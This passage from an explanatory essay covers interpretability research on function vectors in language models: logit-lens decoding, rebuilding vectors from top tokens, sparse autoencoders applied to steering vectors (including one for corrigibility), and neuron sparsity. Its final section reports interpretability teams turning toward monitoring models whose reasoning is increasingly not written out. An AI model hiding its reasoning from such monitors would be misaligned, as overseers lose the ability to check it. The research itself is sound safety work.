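1. They ran the model on prompts with correct examples of a task $t$ and recorded the average output $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ of each head $j$ in each layer $\ell$.
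2. They ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, so that *hot* might be paired with *small*. The model then had much more trouble inferring the task.
3. During these runs, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head, averaged the increases over all tasks, and selected the set $A$ of ten heads with the largest average.

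The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

Ten heads are about 2% of the total, so a small part of the model is enough to produce a working vector. But the sum is a vector with 4,096 unnamed entries, and knowing which heads produce it does not explain what those entries mean.

To test the vectors, Todd and colleagues added them at layer 9. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% without examples and from 39.1% to 90.8% with shuffled examples. In the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words that the model gets right when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers.

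The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the country-to-capital vector it continues with Amsterdam.

A function vector works differently from the offset between two word vectors. An offset has to move a word directly to the answer, so no fixed offset can turn every word into its opposite. If adding an offset $d$ to *hot* gave *cold*, adding $d$ again would have to give *hot*, which is possible only if $d$ is zero. A function vector avoids this problem because it can instead change what the later layers compute. This fits the finding that function vectors have much less effect when added at late layers, where little computation remains.

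### Reading the vector as a list of words

The usual way to read such a vector is to treat it as if it were the model's final running vector. The model's last step normalizes that vector and takes its dot product with a fixed vector $u_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. It then converts the results into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\bigl(u_i\cdot \mathrm{norm}(v)\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(u_j\cdot \mathrm{norm}(v)\bigr)}.$$

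One can apply the same step to a vector from any layer and list the most probable tokens. Researchers call this method the logit lens. For Todd and colleagues' function vectors, it gave these results:

| Task | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
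| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Capitalize the word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| English to French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr" |

Most of these lists are easy to interpret, but they mainly show what kind of answer the task requires. A reader who sees Moscow, Bangkok and Paris can tell that the answers are capitals, but not that the inputs are countries. A vector for matching famous buildings with their cities might produce a similar list. Only the antonym list suggests the relation itself. The French list suggests almost nothing, although its vector works.

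### Rebuilding a vector from its top tokens

Todd and colleagues then tested whether the most probable tokens contain enough information to recreate the vector's effect. This is the closest modern counterpart of Turney's truncation test. They kept only the probabilities of the top 100 tokens and searched for a new vector that decodes to this shortened list. They also built a vector to match the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens. The table shows the model's accuracy on words given without examples after adding each vector.

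| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Average | 52.2% | 16.9% | 32.7% |

GPT-J averages 5.5% without any vector. The top 100 tokens restore about 24% of the function vector's gain over that baseline, and the full list restores about 58%. For four of the six tasks, the top 100 tokens appear to restore almost nothing. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector usually contains necessary information that its top tokens do not express.

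Country to capital is the exception, since the vector built from 100 tokens did better than the one built from all of them. The standard deviations between runs were large (18.5 and 15.1 points), so the difference may be due to chance. But the top 100 tokens clearly helped. Perhaps making capitals more probable in general is enough here, because the country's name then makes the right one more likely.

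Setting entries to zero keeps part of the original vector, whereas this procedure builds a new vector that only has to produce the right probabilities. Many very different vectors with 4,096 entries can approximately match a list of 100 tokens, and the search is not constrained to find one near the original. A low score therefore shows that the top tokens do not determine the vector, but not that removing everything unrelated to those tokens would stop the vector from working.

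The method loses some information even when it rebuilds vectors from all tokens. The matches were only approximate, whereas an exact match to 50,000 probabilities should almost completely determine the direction of a vector with only 4,096 entries. Normalization also removes the vector's length, which matters when adding the vector to others. Some of the loss with 100 tokens probably has the same causes.

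Turney also measured success differently, by comparing the cosines of vectors. Todd and colleagues added the vector to a model and measured what the model did, which is stronger evidence that the vector has a role in the task. They do not report a control with 100 random tokens or with the top tokens of another task, which would show whether, for instance, the 23.3% for plurals depends on the particular words in the list.

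### The same test on steps of reasoning

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, repeated the top-100 test on vectors for steps in a longer calculation. They used Microsoft's Phi-4 model and the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They grouped the model's internal vectors into 50 clusters, including one that was active when the model chose the nearest city. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads selected by Todd and colleagues' method.

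Adding the resulting vectors made the corresponding steps occur more often or earlier. The table gives the change relative to Phi-4 without an added vector.

| Vector | Measure | Original | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the nearest-city rule | +56.1% | +21.1% |
| Generate path | Number of different routes | +143.9% | +62.0% |
| Compute distance | Position of the first distance calculation | −86.5% | −71.9% |
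| Final answer | Position of the final answer | −81.5% | −16.2% |
| Compare or verify, second cluster | Number of verification words | +706.5% | +71.7% |
| Compare or verify, first cluster | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +2,458.5% |

In five of the six cases, the rebuilt vector had 10% to 83% of the original's effect. This supports Todd and colleagues' conclusion, although 83% is a lot to recover from a short list of tokens. In the sixth, it had more than twice the original's effect. The measure counts comparison words, so a vector that strongly promotes such words could raise the count without making the model compare more routes.

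Another experiment suggests that this explanation is too simple. Lippl and colleagues added the original vectors just before the model's last step, where they can only make certain tokens more or less probable. The vector from the last row then raised the number of comparison words by at most 44%, instead of 1,104%. For the other vectors in the table, this direct effect was between 22% and 49% of the full effect. Most of the effect therefore depends on how later layers process the vectors. All these figures are the largest effects over a range of layers or strengths, so they show what the vectors can do under favourable conditions.

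### Vectors that work but decode to nonsense

Larger and more varied tests have found the vectors to be even less readable. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied 12 tasks, ranging from antonyms and capitals to spelling a word backwards, with eight differently worded prompts for each. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each of Nadaf's function vectors is the average internal vector for prompts with examples minus the average for prompts without them.

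When Nadaf decoded these vectors with the logit lens, the top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", even for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations, where the vectors could raise accuracy above 90%. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top tokens were correct answers to any of the test questions, depending on the model. The vector for giving a word's first letter was a partial exception, because about 82% of its top tokens in the basic Llama model were single characters, though not specifically the right letters.

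Todd and colleagues may have got readable lists for past tenses and plurals because they made their vectors differently. They added up the outputs of ten selected heads, which leaves out much of what a model's running vector contains, while Nadaf subtracted one average from another, which keeps every difference between the two kinds of prompt. Nadaf's count is also strict, because a plausible plural such as "helmets" counts only if it is the answer to a test question. But that strictness cannot explain the meaningless fragments.

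Nadaf also asked a different question: whether the answer is visible inside the model when no vector has been added. The lens succeeded on a task if, at its best layer, it placed the right answer among the ten most probable tokens for more than 10% of the words. Steering succeeded if adding the vector produced more than 10% correct answers. The 12 tasks and six models give 72 combinations:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
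|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected to find answers that the lens could read but steering could not produce. This happened in only three cases, all in Mistral models, while in ten cases steering produced answers that the lens could not read. The three cases contradict the paper's statement that steering always does at least as well as the lens. In the basic Llama model, steering's accuracy on capitals reached 88.0%, while the lens's never exceeded 5.6%.

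The lens might fail because the model stores the answer in a form that the final step cannot read. Nadaf first corrected for differences in scale and offset between layers. This check covered 14 cases in which steering worked and the lens failed, rather than the original ten, and the gap remained in 13 of them. Nadaf then trained a small neural network, which found the answers in five of the original ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the network reached 91.2%, compared with 8.1% for the lens.

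A control with randomly reassigned answers showed why the results from such networks need caution. For the colours of objects, the network scored between 82% and 88% in all six models, but the control scored at least as well, because a list of ten common colours includes most of the right answers whatever the object is. The five remaining failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because the network had fewer than 100 words to learn from in each task.

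The scoring may also account for part of the gap between steering and the lens. Steering usually counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next one. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's next-token prediction, so a steered model that answered immediately would score well there. Yet even after steering, the lens found at most 7.8% of the capitals in the basic Llama model. Many of the correct answers probably came a few tokens later, or began with a token that the lens scoring did not include. For first letters, steering could also be marked correct by chance, because a single letter can easily appear in three tokens of text.

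Nadaf interprets function vectors as instructions for a computation rather than as answers. The layer results support this interpretation at least partly. In the examples Nadaf highlights, the vectors work best when added between layers 2 and 8, while the lens can read answers only from about layer 28 onwards. If the vector starts a computation that takes twenty layers, it need not decode to the result. The nonsense tokens therefore show that this decoding method fails, but they don't show that the vector's content is spread over all its entries.

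Cosine similarity also hardly predicted how well one vector could replace another. Nadaf took vectors for the same task from differently worded prompts and tested each with the other wordings. Most worked, but once the task was known, the cosine between two vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in how well one worked in place of the other. Two vectors can therefore trigger the same behaviour without being especially similar.

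### Rewriting a vector as a few features

Function vectors seem to have meaningful parts. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly for that task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French (6%, compared with 16%). Where the arithmetic works, it suggests that "last item" and "capital" are separable, although neither is a single entry or token.

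Sparse autoencoders look for such parts systematically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few directions at a time, chosen from a list of thousands. For an internal vector $x$, it calculates

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and training keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry of $f$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it has its highest values. If a function vector needed only three or four features with clear names, it would be both concentrated and readable on these axes.

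Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried to read vectors for tasks such as antonyms and translation directly, mainly in the model Gemma 1 2B. They made each vector by averaging the model's internal vectors at the arrows in prompts like "hot → cold". An autoencoder applied to these vectors produced more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The autoencoder's reconstructions also affected the model noticeably less than the original vectors did.

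They then used the autoencoder's answer only as a starting point and adjusted the weights $\theta$ of the features to minimize

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|.$$

The first term measures how badly the model does the task with the rebuilt vector added, and the second is the penalty used in sparse coding. Across several models and autoencoders, this removed 50% to 80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect, and sometimes improving it.

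Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. One feature for antonyms was active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. When Kharlapenko and colleagues added features one at a time, most helped with a single task or with closely related ones. Translation tasks shared a general feature and also needed a separate one for the language.

This is the best evidence that a few readable parts can produce much of a relation vector's effect. But the method, like Turney's pertinence, selects parts by what they do, in this case by how well they make the model do the task. This gives a readable result but does not show how much of the original vector the result describes. When the new vector works better than the original, it cannot be just a shorter description of it.

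### Why difference vectors suit autoencoders badly

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, investigated why the direct approach gives misleading results. A steering vector is any vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, so function vectors are one kind. They used one for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. To calculate it, they took the difference between the model's internal vectors for corrigible and non-corrigible answers to the same question, and averaged it over 340 questions.

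The first problem is that autoencoders learn from ordinary internal vectors, and a difference between two of them is an unfamiliar input. It is much shorter, so the fixed term $b_{\text{enc}}$ can outweigh $W_{\text{enc}}x$. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by entering a vector of zeros, which has no content at all. The autoencoder returned nearly the same features as for the steering vector:

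| Feature | Steering vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These features mostly reflect the autoencoder's constants rather than the steering vector. Making the vector longer doesn't solve this, because the constants compensate for components that all ordinary internal vectors share. Subtracting one vector from another removes those components, and scaling up the difference can't restore them.

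The second problem is that features cannot have negative values, but a difference can point away from a concept. In the corrigibility experiment, 51.2% of the active features were more active for the non-corrigible answers. The steering vector should therefore contain negative amounts of these features, but the autoencoder gives them a value of zero.

The autoencoder can also substitute the wrong feature for the right one. The direction of feature 14004 had a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. A vector consisting only of −1 times the first direction would therefore have a dot product of +0.82 with the second, and the autoencoder would tend to leave out feature 14004 and include feature 3517. Mayne and colleagues found this pattern in their steering vector, although feature 3517 was rarely active for either kind of answer.

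Negative values matter especially for relations, because reversing an offset changes the sign of every entry. A sparse autoencoder could represent king − queen and queen − king with entirely different features.

Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the internal vectors for both answers first, then subtracting one set of features from the other. This gives the autoencoder only familiar inputs and allows negative results, but errors from the two decompositions may add up. Kharlapenko and colleagues adjust the weights, which avoids the unfamiliar input but does not by itself settle how to describe a negative component. Their vectors are averages rather than differences, so negative components may matter less than they would for Nadaf's.

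### Do a few neurons suffice?

Recent work on individual neurons gives more support to the idea that content is concentrated in a few entries. In a language model, neurons are entries of the intermediate vectors inside each layer, and the layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Rotating these vectors would therefore change what the model computes, so neurons are better candidates for natural axes than the entries of the running vector.

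testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarizes an experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire that resembles top-N truncation. It used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92% of the neuron activations increased the models' prediction error by only 2.9%. In a vector of normally distributed random numbers, the largest 8% of the entries would hold about 38% of the squared length, so a loss this small suggests that neuron activity is much more concentrated than that.

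This result still needs a random control and a test on tasks with many steps, such as the mathematics problems in the experiments on deleted entries.

Single neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers once thought. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations.

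Even if nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, a relation could involve thousands of them, just as an LRA vector can involve hundreds of readable patterns. These neuron results also don't test relation vectors directly. A direct test could add the antonym vector to a model, find the neurons whose activity changes most, and keep only those changes. If the model still produced antonyms with the changes to the top 20 neurons, but not with the changes to 20 random ones, the effect would be concentrated in a few neurons.

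### From complete explanations to useful readings

Interpretability teams at two leading AI companies now focus less on explaining models completely. For years, Anthropic's team mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

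One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output may reveal less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

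Translating relation vectors into text has the advantage of not requiring a few large entries or a good set of axes, since a sentence can summarize a pattern spread over the whole vector. But the tests of natural language autoencoders showed that a text can identify a vector well and still contain false statements about it.

Methods for reading vectors as lists of words are improving too. The logit lens treats a vector from an early layer as if it came from the last one. Anthropic's Jacobian lens instead uses derivatives, which measure how small changes at one layer affect later results, and averages them over many positions in texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar internal vectors, averages the derivatives separately for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably found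 the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. It would be worth applying to function vectors, which have their greatest effect at early layers, where the ordinary lens is least suitable.
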